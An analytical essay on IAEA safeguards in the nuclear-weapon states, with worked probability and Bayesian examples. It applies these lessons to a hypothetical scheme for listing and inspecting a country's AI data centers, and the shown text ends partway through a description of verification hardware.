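Portsmouth is the clearest case of an American plant where the IAEA got useful practice. A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas through long chains of machines, called cascades, to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Inspectors have good reason to look inside the cascade halls, because an operator could rearrange the pipes between the machines to produce uranium for weapons. But centrifuge designs are valuable secrets that could help another country build its own plant, so the operator also has good reason to keep inspectors out.

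At Portsmouth, the IAEA dealt with this conflict through "limited frequency, unannounced access". Inspectors could enter the cascade halls without warning, but only a limited number of times. The operator could not count on having time to hide a change, and the inspectors saw less of the technology than they would have on constant visits.

A nuclear-weapon state is a convenient place to try such methods because inspectors who make a mistake there don't risk missing a country's first bomb. A trial there also tests the method in a working plant whose operator worries about secrets, which a mock-up can't reproduce. But the evidence for this benefit mainly shows that the IAEA had opportunities to learn. The State Department's history says inspectors had access to the cascade halls, but it doesn't describe what they learned or how it changed their work elsewhere.

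### Surplus weapons material

In September 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would put nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. The Cold War had ended, and the United States was dismantling warheads. The government wanted to show other countries that the dismantlement was open and irreversible, and that the United States was keeping its NPT commitments.

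The IAEA then applied safeguards to highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and to plutonium at the Hanford site in Washington State. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, writing in the mid-1990s, expected plutonium at Rocky Flats in Colorado to follow. The IAEA was also due to verify highly enriched uranium that the United States had brought from Kazakhstan in 1994 under Project Sapphire. The US government was also working to bring its gaseous diffusion plants, an older type of enrichment plant, under safeguards.

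All three American sites had served the weapons programme, but the United States could still open part of them to inspectors without a new treaty, using an agreement designed for civilian reactors and fuel plants. A voluntary list can therefore include part of a sensitive site if the government wants it to.

The bureau does not give the quantities of uranium and plutonium, so its account isn't enough to work out what share of the surplus the inspectors saw. It is also hard to judge how irreversible the arrangement was. Inspectors could confirm that stored material was still there, but the government kept its usual right to withdraw it, even for weapons.

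Dilution offers much stronger assurance. Highly enriched uranium contains a large share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An operator can mix it with uranium that contains much less, until the product is suitable only for reactors. If the original material has an enrichment of *h*, the diluting material *d* and the product *p*, each tonne of the original needs

(*h* − *p*) / (*p* − *d*) tonnes of diluting material.

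Suppose an operator dilutes uranium enriched to 90 per cent with natural uranium, at 0.7 per cent, to make reactor fuel at 4 per cent. Each tonne of the enriched uranium needs (90 − 4) / (4 − 0.7), or about 26 tonnes, of natural uranium and makes about 27 tonnes of fuel. A government that wanted its weapons material back would have to enrich the uranium again, which takes time and a suitable plant.

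Inspectors could verify this step at the two dilution projects in the NRC's count. The NRC does not connect those projects to Clinton's announcement, so they may not have included any of the uranium at Y-12. By 2024 the IAEA had only one American storage facility under safeguards, compared with at least two sites in the mid-1990s. That change alone doesn't show whether the United States diluted the missing material, moved it to another store or withdrew it from inspection.

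This use of the American agreement came closest to disarmament. It let an outside body confirm that particular material from the weapons programme was in storage. Unless somebody physically changed the material, the assurance lasted only as long as the United States kept it in storage.

### Should the IAEA inspect more in the nuclear-weapon states?

Many states without nuclear weapons regard the present arrangement as discriminatory. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, asked the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards in a working paper for a 2025 preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group that includes Japan and other American allies, made a milder request in 2013. It called for the IAEA to apply safeguards to more facilities in those states, according to the Hiroshima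 Organization for Global Peace. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, has also argued for wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states.

One argument for doing so is that unequal rules make it harder to tighten inspections elsewhere. Western governments want every state without nuclear weapons to adopt an additional protocol. Brazil replied in 2025 that the protocol is voluntary, and cited treaty members' 2010 plan, under which comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should apply universally once all nuclear weapons are gone. The Non-Aligned Movement likewise insists that voluntary measures should not become legal duties. These governments may have other reasons for resisting inspections, but the exemption for the nuclear-weapon states gives them a hard argument to answer.

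Wider safeguards could also prepare inspectors for a treaty banning the production of nuclear material for weapons. To verify such a ban, they would need access to enrichment and reprocessing plants in the nuclear-weapon states. If they already worked in the civilian plants, they would know the equipment and have baseline measurements. Governments have discussed such a treaty for decades without agreeing on one, so this benefit may never arrive.

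The argument against inspecting nuclear-weapon states is that the IAEA would spend scarce money to learn very little. These states already have bombs and may lawfully make more. Inspectors could check every American power reactor without limiting the American arsenal or detecting a new nuclear-armed state. Even von Baeckmann, who defended the inspections, agreed that they do not directly help prevent proliferation.

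The cost objection is convincing for ordinary reactors, but much less so for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are far fewer and matter more because they can produce weapons material. Britain told other treaty members that all its enrichment and reprocessing had taken place under safeguards since 1998. All three plants that the IAEA inspected in France in 2024 were enrichment or reprocessing plants, and inspecting them took only 61 person-days in total. The same level of effort at civilian enrichment plants in Russia and the United States would be a small part of the IAEA's work. Cost therefore explains why the IAEA doesn't inspect hundreds of reactors, but it can't fully explain why those enrichment plants are missing from the 2024 table.

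Even if inspections covered every sensitive plant, states would still have the right to withdraw plutonium and other material whenever they liked. Adding plants would therefore give inspectors more to count without committing the states to anything. A promise never to use listed material for weapons would address the complaint more directly, and it would require almost nothing more of the IAEA, since inspectors already measure the material at selected plants. It would also limit the nuclear-weapon states' freedom, which is presumably why they have preferred offers they can take back.

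Access under the additional protocols is just as uneven. The American protocol lets inspectors go beyond the selected plants on terms similar to those for states without nuclear weapons, except for the national security exclusion. The British and French protocols allow fewer such visits, and the Chinese and Russian protocols allow none.

The 2026 review conference settled none of this. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), it closed in New York on 22 May without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so, although its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had produced four versions of a text. Hassan Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, identifies a dispute between the United States and Iran as the main obstacle on the last day. The United States insisted that the text mention Iran's failure to comply with its safeguards obligations, and Iran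 refused.

The drafts also show how little scrutiny the nuclear-weapon states were willing to accept. Earlier versions would have required them, in every review cycle, to present reports on how they were carrying out the treaty and discuss them with other members. The last version limited the requirement to the next cycle, dropped the "interactive discussion" and moved the presentations to a "private plenary", which probably excluded international organisations and civil society. Elbahtimy writes that many states without nuclear weapons attributed the final cuts to heavy lobbying by the nuclear-armed states. Even the weaker version failed with the rest of the text, and the next review conference is not due until 2031.

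## What does inspecting listed sites reveal about unlisted ones?

Inspecting a listed site reveals very little about an unlisted one unless something connects the two, such as a shipment of uranium that the accounts can't explain. Such a link can expose a hidden plant in a state that has promised to declare everything. It usually proves nothing in a nuclear-weapon state, because the state may lawfully run plants it never listed.

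### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it includes everything it should. Suppose a state declares 100 kilograms of plutonium at one plant, and inspectors measure 100 kilograms there. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state also keeps 50 kilograms in a secret store that it was obliged to declare.

Inspectors test the correctness of a declaration when they count fuel, check seals and measure samples at a declared site. To test its completeness, they have to look for something undeclared that could be anywhere in the country. The IAEA took on both tasks when it began applying comprehensive safeguards agreements in the 1970s, but it did little about completeness for the next twenty years, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov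 and Shea, 2020). The agency thought that a wholly secret programme would leave no signs its inspectors could detect, and that no government would let them search its territory for one. It expected countries to tell it if their own intelligence services found something.

The IAEA did allow for hidden plants when it set its deadlines for detecting diversion. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Carlson and his co-authors explain that the agency based these deadlines on the time a state would need to turn the material into a form usable in weapons, assuming the state already had secret plants to do so.

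Under a voluntary offer agreement, a state does not have to list all its facilities, so the IAEA does not check whether the list is complete. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines undeclared material as material that a state was obliged to declare and did not. An American weapons plant missing from the eligible list is therefore not "undeclared" in the IAEA's sense, though the word has a broader meaning in "undeclared compute".

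### What the IAEA concludes about each state

The IAEA publishes a conclusion each year for every group of states, and the wording depends on which agreements those states have signed. The table combines the aims in the glossary with the IAEA's conclusions for 2024.

| Agreements in force | What the IAEA tries to detect | Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation finished | Diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
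| The same agreements, evaluation unfinished | The same | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | The same, with less information and access | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Agreements for particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | Diversion or misuse of those items | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
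| Voluntary offer agreement | Withdrawal of material from selected facilities, except as the agreement allows | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows | 5 |

The IAEA calls the conclusion in the first row the "broader conclusion", and it is the only one that covers completeness. To reach it, the agency must compare everything it knows about a state, including the state's accounts and declarations, inspection results, and outside evidence such as open sources and information from other governments, and resolve every anomaly. In 2025 its evidence included more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua.

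This takes years. The IAEA drew its first broader conclusion in 1999 and had drawn it for 24 states by 2005. The total for 2025 was 75 states, with evaluations of another 63 unfinished, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). A state without an additional protocol can't get the broader conclusion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that without the protocol's measures, the agency can't give credible assurance that such a state has no undeclared material.

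The IAEA bases even the broader conclusion on having found "no indication" of undeclared activity, which does not prove that there is none. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, argues that inspectors can never definitively prove compliance with safeguards in general, though they may be able to prove a violation beyond doubt. Still, a finding of "no indication" is far stronger evidence after a search of the whole country than after a search of three plants.

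The IAEA's conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states depends entirely on which facilities it has selected. In 2005 it selected no facilities from Russia's list. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2005* therefore gives a conclusion for only four of the five states, although Russia's agreement was in force and its list still existed. For Russia, the agency only evaluated reports of nuclear imports and exports that year.

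The wording has also become more careful. For 2005 the IAEA concluded that material in the selected facilities "remained in peaceful activities". By 2023 it concluded that the material had either remained in peaceful activities or been withdrawn as the state's agreement allows. A reader of the later version can't tell whether any material was withdrawn.

### The odds of catching a violation

France had 17 facilities open to IAEA inspection in 2024, and the IAEA selected three. Suppose that one of the 17 is breaking the rules, that the IAEA picks its three at random, and that inspectors always detect a violation at a site they visit. The chance of catching the violator is

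3/17 ≈ 18 per cent.

If two sites are breaking the rules, the first escapes selection with probability 14/17. Given that it does, the second escapes with probability 13/16. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (14/17 × 13/16) ≈ 33 per cent.

To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a single violator, the IAEA would have to inspect 16 of the 17 sites. Repeated random sampling can partly make up for a small sample. If the agency inspected a new random sample of three sites every year, and the violator kept violating, the chance of catching it within five years would be 1 − (14/17)<sup>5</sup>, or about 62 per cent. If the IAEA went back to the same three sites each year, the chance would stay at 18 per cent.

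The chance of detecting a violation at an unlisted site is zero in all of these cases. Inspecting more listed sites, or spending longer at each, doesn't change that.

Clean results from a small sample are also weak evidence about the other listed sites. If 10 of the 17 sites were violating, three random inspections would still all come back clean about 5 per cent of the time. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three clean results therefore rule out only violations at 11 or more of the 17.

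In practice the IAEA chooses plants deliberately, and the three it selected in France are of the kinds where a diversion would matter most. Suppose analysts believe that any violation in France has a 70 per cent chance of being at one of those three. Choosing them instead of picking at random would then raise the chance of detection from 18 to 70 per cent without any extra inspections.

However, a government that can predict the choice can move the forbidden work to one of the other 14 sites, where the chance of detection is zero. The IAEA could guard against this by always inspecting the two most sensitive plants and drawing the third at random from the other 15. Each of those 15 would have about a 7 per cent chance of being inspected each year. Inspecting only the most sensitive plants also makes a clean result weak evidence about the rest of the list, because a fuel store may have better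 or worse controls than an enrichment plant and nobody has drawn a fair sample of both.

The state chooses which nuclear sites to list, so inspectors cannot generalise from listed sites to unlisted ones as they could from a random sample. The state knows what happens at every site and may have left some off for the same reason that inspectors would want to see them. Some governments can also remove a site after the IAEA has selected it. That would make inspectors even less likely to see a site the government wants to hide, although a sudden removal would at least attract attention.

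### How far a clean inspection should move an observer

An observer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a clean inspection should reduce suspicion. Suppose a nuclear-weapon state has promised to stop producing material for weapons, and the observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is cheating. Inspectors check its listed sites and find nothing wrong. If the state were cheating at a listed site, the inspectors would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

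The result depends mostly on where a cheat would do the work. Call the starting suspicion *p*, the chance of detection at listed sites *d*, and the chance that a cheat would use unlisted sites *u*. The probability that a cheating state passes the inspection is

1 − *d*(1 − *u*).

An honest state always passes, if inspectors raise no false alarms. The observer's suspicion after a clean inspection should therefore be

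*p*[1 − *d*(1 − *u*)] / (*p*[1 − *d*(1 − *u*)] + 1 − *p*).

If a cheat would use unlisted sites 90 per cent of the time, it passes inspection with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92, and a pass lowers suspicion from 20 per cent to 0.184/0.984, or about 19 per cent. If a cheat would use unlisted sites only 20 per cent of the time, it passes with probability 0.36, and a pass lowers suspicion to about 8 per cent. The next table gives more cases, including one in which inspectors never miss anything at a listed site.

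| Chance that a cheat would use unlisted sites | Suspicion if detection is 80% likely | Suspicion if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.7% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 0% |

In the top row, where a cheat would probably use an unlisted site, better inspections of listed sites help little. Replacing good inspectors with perfect ones lowers suspicion by 0.3 percentage points, to 18.4 per cent, and no number of clean years can lower it further. The Office of Technology Assessment, which did no such calculation, similarly thought that making sure states have no hidden facilities was probably more important than small improvements to safeguards at declared ones.

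These figures also depend on inspectors covering the listed sites well. If they visit only three of 17, chosen at random, the chance of detection is 18 per cent at best. Even in the favourable case, where a cheat would use unlisted sites only 20 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers suspicion only from 20 to about 18 per cent.

Inspections can't measure *u*, so an observer has to estimate it from other evidence, mainly about whether the state has somewhere else to do the work. In a country with one very expensive enrichment plant and no means of building another in secret, *u* may be low, and clean inspections of that plant are valuable. For the five nuclear-weapon states, *u* is probably close to 100 per cent, because they built plants to make weapons material and know which of their sites are on the list. For a state with a partial compute declaration, *u* would depend on whether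 the undeclared data centers had enough chips for the work in question.

Inspecting listed sites also raises *u*, because a cheat has more reason to avoid a site that inspectors visit. Inspections can still make cheating harder, even when their results barely change what an observer should believe. A state that has to build a secret plant spends more money and time than one that can misuse a plant it already has, and a foreign intelligence service may notice the construction. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if safeguards at declared plants deteriorated, diversion from them would become attractive again.

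### Does leaving a site off the list look suspicious?

An observer might hope to learn something from what a list omits. Economists have argued that people reveal something by withholding information. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), each analysed a seller who knows a product's quality and can either prove it or stay silent. They showed that buyers should assume the worst of a silent seller.

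Suppose five states have secretly made 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 kilograms of plutonium, and each can prove its figure by opening its sites. If all five stay silent, observers assume the average, 20 kilograms, for each. The states with 0 and 10 look worse than they are, so they open their sites. Observers now assume 30 kilograms for each of the remaining three, so the state with 20 opens its sites too. The average rises to 35, and the state with 30 follows. Only the state with 40 is still silent, so observers can infer its figure. Economists call this process unravelling.

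In an analysis of the safeguards system, Harvard's Belfer Center observes that a state wishing to show its good standing will provide information and resolve questions, and that a failure to cooperate strengthens suspicion. But it adds that some governments may be reluctant to cooperate even when they have nothing to hide, because they think Western powers have too much influence over the IAEA.

That exception matters because unravelling works only if observers know that an honest party would have disclosed. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), studied company managers who may or may not have received some information. Investors can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for uninformed, and investors lower their valuation of the company less than they would if they knew the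 news. The effect is similar when disclosure would harm the discloser, for example by helping a competitor or exposing a military secret.

A second use of Bayes' rule shows how quickly the suspicion fades. Suppose 20 per cent of a state's sites do forbidden work, and the state leaves all of those off its list. If it lists every innocent site, a missing site is certain to be guilty. If it also leaves off 30 per cent of its innocent sites, the chance that a missing site is guilty is

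0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 45 per cent.

If it leaves off 90 per cent of its innocent sites, the chance is about 22 per cent, hardly more than before anyone looked at the list.

Nuclear-weapon states can have innocent reasons to leave a site out, such as unfinished paperwork or an unrelated military base nearby. India gave another reason in its 2006 plan for dividing its nuclear programme, as published by Outlook India. India said its weapons work had grown out of research on nuclear power and was still embedded in the larger programme, so it was hard to identify facilities with no strategic implications. That may well be true, but a government would also say this if it wanted to keep its options open.

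Grossman and Milgrom's argument therefore applies only weakly to the present nuclear lists. It would apply more strongly if a state could exclude a site only on narrow grounds and had to state which ground it was using, because fewer innocent sites would then be missing.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which required it to declare all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites through the 1980s and did not detect a weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA wide access to the country. Inspectors then found work on uranium enrichment, plutonium separation experiments, and development of a weapon design.

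The Office of Technology Assessment describes the covert programme as "partly in proximity to" the research that Iraq kept under safeguards, which inspectors already visited. Being nearby didn't help them, because their rights and procedures were for checking declared material, and that was mostly where it should have been. The IAEA had expected any secret programme to draw on declared plants at some point and so leave a trace in those plants' accounts, but the Iraqi programme had no obvious links of that kind.

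The IAEA could in principle have demanded a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but Carlson et al. explain that it had no information about where to go. In terms of the earlier calculation, Iraq's *u* was close to 100 per cent, so years of clean inspections should have changed observers' views very little. Observers were wrong to treat findings about the declared sites as findings about the whole country.

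Too much suspicion of what a state has not shown can be as dangerous as too little, and governments have made both mistakes about Iraq. The Belfer Center notes that erroneous conclusions about Iraq's nuclear, chemical, biological and missile activities later led to a devastating war in 2003.

North Korea is the best example of inspections at declared sites exposing something hidden. Soon after inspections began there in 1992, the IAEA found evidence that the country had produced plutonium it hadn't declared. Samples that inspectors took at nuclear facilities contradicted the government's account of its past production. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of what appeared to be nuclear waste stores, and North Korea refused.

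The North Korean and Iraqi cases differ in whether the secret work left traces at places inspectors could visit. North Korea's hidden plutonium came from the same programme as its declared plutonium, so the records and the physical evidence could contradict each other. Iraq had kept its secret programme separate from its declared one.

Inspectors in a nuclear-weapon state could find similar traces but would have much more trouble interpreting them. If inspectors at a listed American plant found signs that some of its uranium had come from an unlisted plant, they would learn that the unlisted plant exists but not whether the United States had broken a promise, because such transfers are allowed.

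When a state must declare everything, outsiders can also reveal a violation by finding an undeclared site. In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The IAEA later judged that it was very likely a nuclear reactor and that Syria should have declared it. The agency's inspections of Syria's declared sites had not uncovered the building. But once somebody else had found it, the omission was itself a violation, because Syria had a comprehensive agreement. A satellite photograph of an unlisted reactor in one of the five nuclear-weapon states would not show a violation.

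### India's divided reactors

India, which never joined the NPT, tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In July 2005 it agreed with the United States to resume civilian nuclear trade, and in March 2006 it published a plan to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones. India would decide which facilities were civilian and when to offer them for safeguards. In that respect the plan resembles a voluntary offer, but India also promised not to use the safeguarded items for any military purpose, a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states' agreements do not contain.

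The plan put 14 of India's 22 reactors under safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress. Those 14 produced about 65 per cent of the country's nuclear power. The service pointed out that this gave less assurance than comprehensive safeguards. It also noted that experts cared about which types of facility were listed as well as how many, because some types pose a much greater risk than others.

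The IPCS, a research institute in New Delhi, calculated that four of the eight reactors left out could in theory produce about 280 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than 40 bombs. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, it would be enough for 35. An observer who knew only that 65 per cent of the output was under safeguards could not work out how much plutonium the other reactors could produce.

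India's nuclear facilities also don't divide neatly into two groups. The Belfer Center's *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* identifies a third group of facilities that are civilian but not under safeguards. It finds that the connections between the groups are not transparent, and that some civilian facilities may add to India's stock of unsafeguarded weapons-usable material even while operating under certain provisions of India's agreement with the IAEA.

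The main dispute was about uranium. India had little to spare, and the American deal would let it buy fuel abroad for the reactors under safeguards. Critics argued that India could then use its own uranium for weapons. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year, burns 250 in power reactors and uses 50 for weapons. It then places some of its power reactors under safeguards and imports the 150 tonnes they need. It can now use as much as 200 tonnes of its own uranium for weapons, four times as much as before. Inspectors would still correctly conclude that none of the imported uranium had been diverted.

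*Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) reported the concern that the separation plan might allow India to expand its weapons production rapidly. Supporters of the deal replied that India already had enough uranium for a much larger arsenal than it was building, so uranium supply was not limiting the size of its arsenal. If they were right, imports would free uranium that India had no plans to use in weapons.

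Later evidence gives the critics only limited support. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) found that the plutonium in India's weapons came mainly from a few small reactors built for that purpose, with a smaller amount from power reactors. Nine years after the plan, India did not appear to have turned its unlisted power reactors into a large source of bomb material. But this doesn't settle whether imported fuel made it easier to supply the small reactors. India is not open about its stocks, so outsiders have to estimate them, and inspections don't help because they cover the listed sites.

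A state with a partial compute declaration could free up capacity in the same way. It could buy more chips for its declared data centers, move commercial work there from its undeclared ones, and use the freed capacity for military or secret projects. Inspectors might confirm that every declared chip, including the new ones, was doing civilian work, even though buying the new chips had made the other projects possible.

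## How would an eligible list of data centers work?

A government could list its data centers, leaving out those it considers too sensitive, and let an inspecting body choose a few from the list. The United States already does this with its nuclear plants, and most of the paperwork would be reusable. The harder part would be inspecting the chosen sites. Nuclear inspectors mainly measure material, which is hard to move unnoticed. Inspectors at a data center could count the chips, but the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a military model the next.

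No international body inspects AI data centers today, so any design has to combine nuclear practice with research on verifying AI agreements. Suppose a state called Norland has 40 large data centers, totaling 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and decides to offer some of the centers for inspection.

### Nominating the sites

The NRC can nominate every commercial nuclear plant in the United States because it licenses each one. Norland has no register of data centers, so it first passes a law requiring operators to report their sites to a regulator. The law needs a size threshold, and a high one would let a company avoid reporting by splitting its chips among several buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips might together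 carry out a large training run. Norland therefore sets its threshold at 5,000 H100-equivalents. Its 40 large data centers all exceed that, and the regulator nominates them.

The law binds the companies that own most of these sites, as it does the owners of American reactors. Foreign companies run many of the world's data centers, which complicates the list. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment, which the researchers used as a rough measure of computing power. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects.

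Norland can list its largest data center even if an American company runs it, because the site is on Norland's territory. But the United States can also claim authority over the company, and it might object to foreign inspectors seeing records about American customers. Norland could ask for the United States' written consent before listing the site. The list should also assign each site to the country where it is located, so that two governments can't both take credit for declaring the same chips.

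### What an entry would state

The American nuclear list gives a reactor's capacity but not how much uranium is on the site. A data center list would be little use without a chip count, because the building and its power supply matter only for the chips they support. The entry for one of Norland's sites might look like this.

| Item | Entry for site 11 | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A named town, with the exact address and site plan on file | Town public, the rest confidential |
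| Owner and operator | A Norland cloud company | Public |
| Power for computing equipment | 78 megawatts | Public |
| Chips | 60,000 H100s, with serial numbers on file | Total public, serial numbers confidential |
| Main purpose | Running a chatbot for the public | Public |
| Fast links to other data centers | None | Confidential |
| Planned changes | 4,000 more chips within three months | Confidential |

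Inspectors could check some of these items against one another. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 60,000 of them need about 78 megawatts. If site 11 drew 150 megawatts for computing, either the listed chip count would be too low or the site would hold a lot of other equipment.

The European Union already collects part of this information. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators report a data center's name, owner, operator, municipality, opening date, floor area and the power demand of its installed computing equipment in kilowatts. The reports are meant to measure energy use, so a list for AI would have to add the chips and network links.

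The links matter because a data center's boundaries are less clear than a nuclear plant's. Two sites with a fast connection may be able to train one model together, so the inspecting body should be free to treat them as one facility. If a listed site has a fast link to an unlisted one, Norland would have to either cut the link or disclose it, which would reveal something about the unlisted site.

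Norland should update the list every three months. The American nuclear list can be a year or more out of date, and in that time a data center could double its stock of chips.

### Applying the security exclusion

Norland's defence ministry has 60 days to remove sites, the same time that the Pentagon allows for nuclear plants. It removes ten:

- four that belong to the armed forces and intelligence services
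- three company sites that do mostly classified work
- two ordinary commercial sites next to a naval base
- one whose owner has not finished the security paperwork

The remaining 30 sites go on the list, with 900,000 H100-equivalents. The ten left out are larger on average and hold 600,000.

Norland could have avoided the two exclusions near the naval base by building those data centers elsewhere. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centers away from military equipment. An inspector who walks through a data center sees the building, servers and cables they came to check. But seeing advanced weapons and some industrial machinery can reveal secrets, so putting AI servers beside them makes an otherwise easily inspected building very hard to inspect.

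Governments can follow this advice before they agree on any list. Following it would also make absences from the list more informative, since fewer sites would be missing for innocent reasons. The drawback is that a military may want its data centers on a guarded base with its own power supply, and Norland would lose little by putting data centers there if they do classified work anyway.

Putting civilian and military computing in separate buildings does not stop the military from using the civilian data centers. Somebody who wants to use civilian plutonium in a warhead has to take it out of the plant, past the cameras and seals, but Norland's army only needs an account with the cloud company to use a civilian data center. Site 11 would look the same to an inspector before and after the army became a customer, so the label "civilian data center" would no longer mean much.

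One remedy is to put military work in a separate hall with its own network. Inspectors could check the walls, doors and cables around the hall without seeing inside, much as nuclear inspectors account for what enters and leaves a commercially sensitive process. The list would then state how many chips are in the hall and mark them as exempt. Harack and colleagues suggest allowing a limited number of exempt sites or workloads at first and tightening the limit over time. They note that other states could get an idea of how much computing power goes to military AI from the number and size of the exemptions.

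Norland could also make a sealed record of the ten excluded sites. It would write an entry for each site and publish the entry's "hash", a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from the text. If Norland added some random text to the entry before producing the hash, nobody could work out the entry from the hash. Any later change to the entry would produce a different hash, so Norland could reveal the entry years later and prove that it had not altered the text. This wouldn't prove that the entry was true when written, so Harack and colleagues recommend revealing some entries at random or in response to a challenge.

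### Selecting four sites

The inspecting body now chooses from the 30 listed sites. It picks site 3 because that site is the largest, and draws sites 11 and 19 by lot. It asks site 26 only for reports, because its owner competes with the owner of site 3 and would otherwise bear none of the burden.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Declared purpose | Type of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120,000 | Training AI models | Full |
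| 11 | 60,000 | Running a chatbot | Full |
| 19 | 20,000 | University research | Full |
| 26 | 50,000 | Renting chips to companies | Reporting only |

All four sites must supply design information: a floor plan, the server layout, the power supply, the network, and the operator's own system for tracking chips. They must also send a starting inventory with serial numbers, a monthly report of chips arriving and leaving, and notice of any training run above an agreed size. Inspectors may visit site 26 to confirm that the building matches its plan, but they may not count the chips there. At the other three sites, they may count chips, install cameras, examine records, and arrive for some inspections without warning.

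The nuclear deadlines would be too slow. The 45-day deadline for design information is half the length of a 90-day training run, and the first American facility attachments took about a year. Norland and the inspecting body should therefore agree on standard terms before any data center is selected, so that cameras can go up within days of selection.

### What inspectors could check now

Inspectors could begin with an account much like the one for nuclear material. Suppose site 11 opens the quarter with 60,000 chips, receives 4,000 and sends away 1,500 that have failed. It should have

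60,000 + 4,000 − 1,500 = 62,500 chips.

Unlike plutonium, chips come in whole numbers and have serial numbers, so any difference means a mistake in the records or a missing chip.

Counting every chip would take too long to do often. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could check a site in detail once, then return for random inspections and whenever the operator changes the hardware. If 625 chips (1 per cent of the total) were missing from site 11, a random sample of 300 serial numbers would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time.

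That sample would only reveal whether a site had fewer chips than declared. A state that wanted to hide computing power would install more chips than it declared. So inspectors should also pick server positions at random and check that the chips they find there are on the inventory. For this, they would need the site plan and the right to open any room that could hold a server.

Between visits, cameras could monitor the servers, and guards or sensors could monitor the doors and loading bays that chips would have to pass through. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that governments could set up chip registries and counts in under a year, and joint monitoring of entrances in under two years. American and Soviet inspectors did similar work at more sensitive places when they visited each other's missile sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

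Inspectors could also read the electricity meter. Total power use gives a fair estimate of how heavily the chips are being used, but little information about what they are computing. Harack and colleagues report that even detailed measurements from inside a data center can't yet reliably identify what its chips are doing, and an operator who wanted to mislead inspectors could make this harder.

An inspector can confirm that site 3 has 120,000 chips and is busy, but not whether it is training the model its operator reported. This is the largest gap in a list meant to reassure other states about AI. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify detailed rules about data center computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

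Scher and Thiergart describe an approach called compute accounting, in which an operator records what its chips did and shows that too little unexplained time remains for a forbidden training run. At site 3, the total for a 30-day month is

120,000 × 24 × 30 = 86.4 million chip-hours.

If the operator can prove what the chips did for 80 per cent of that time, about 17 million chip-hours remain unaccounted for. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, nearly as much as a run on 10,000 H100s for 90 days. The operator could therefore account for most of the chips' time and still hide a substantial training run every month.

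### What needs new equipment

To learn what the chips are doing without seeing the company's secrets, inspectors would need extra hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, sets out a design that operators could add to existing data centers. At site 3 it would work as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the data that passes between servers, and compute a hash of each piece.
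2. The inspecting body receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
3. The inspecting body later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must load the matching data into an isolated computer.
4. That computer checks the data against the hashes and gives an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the servers were training a model.

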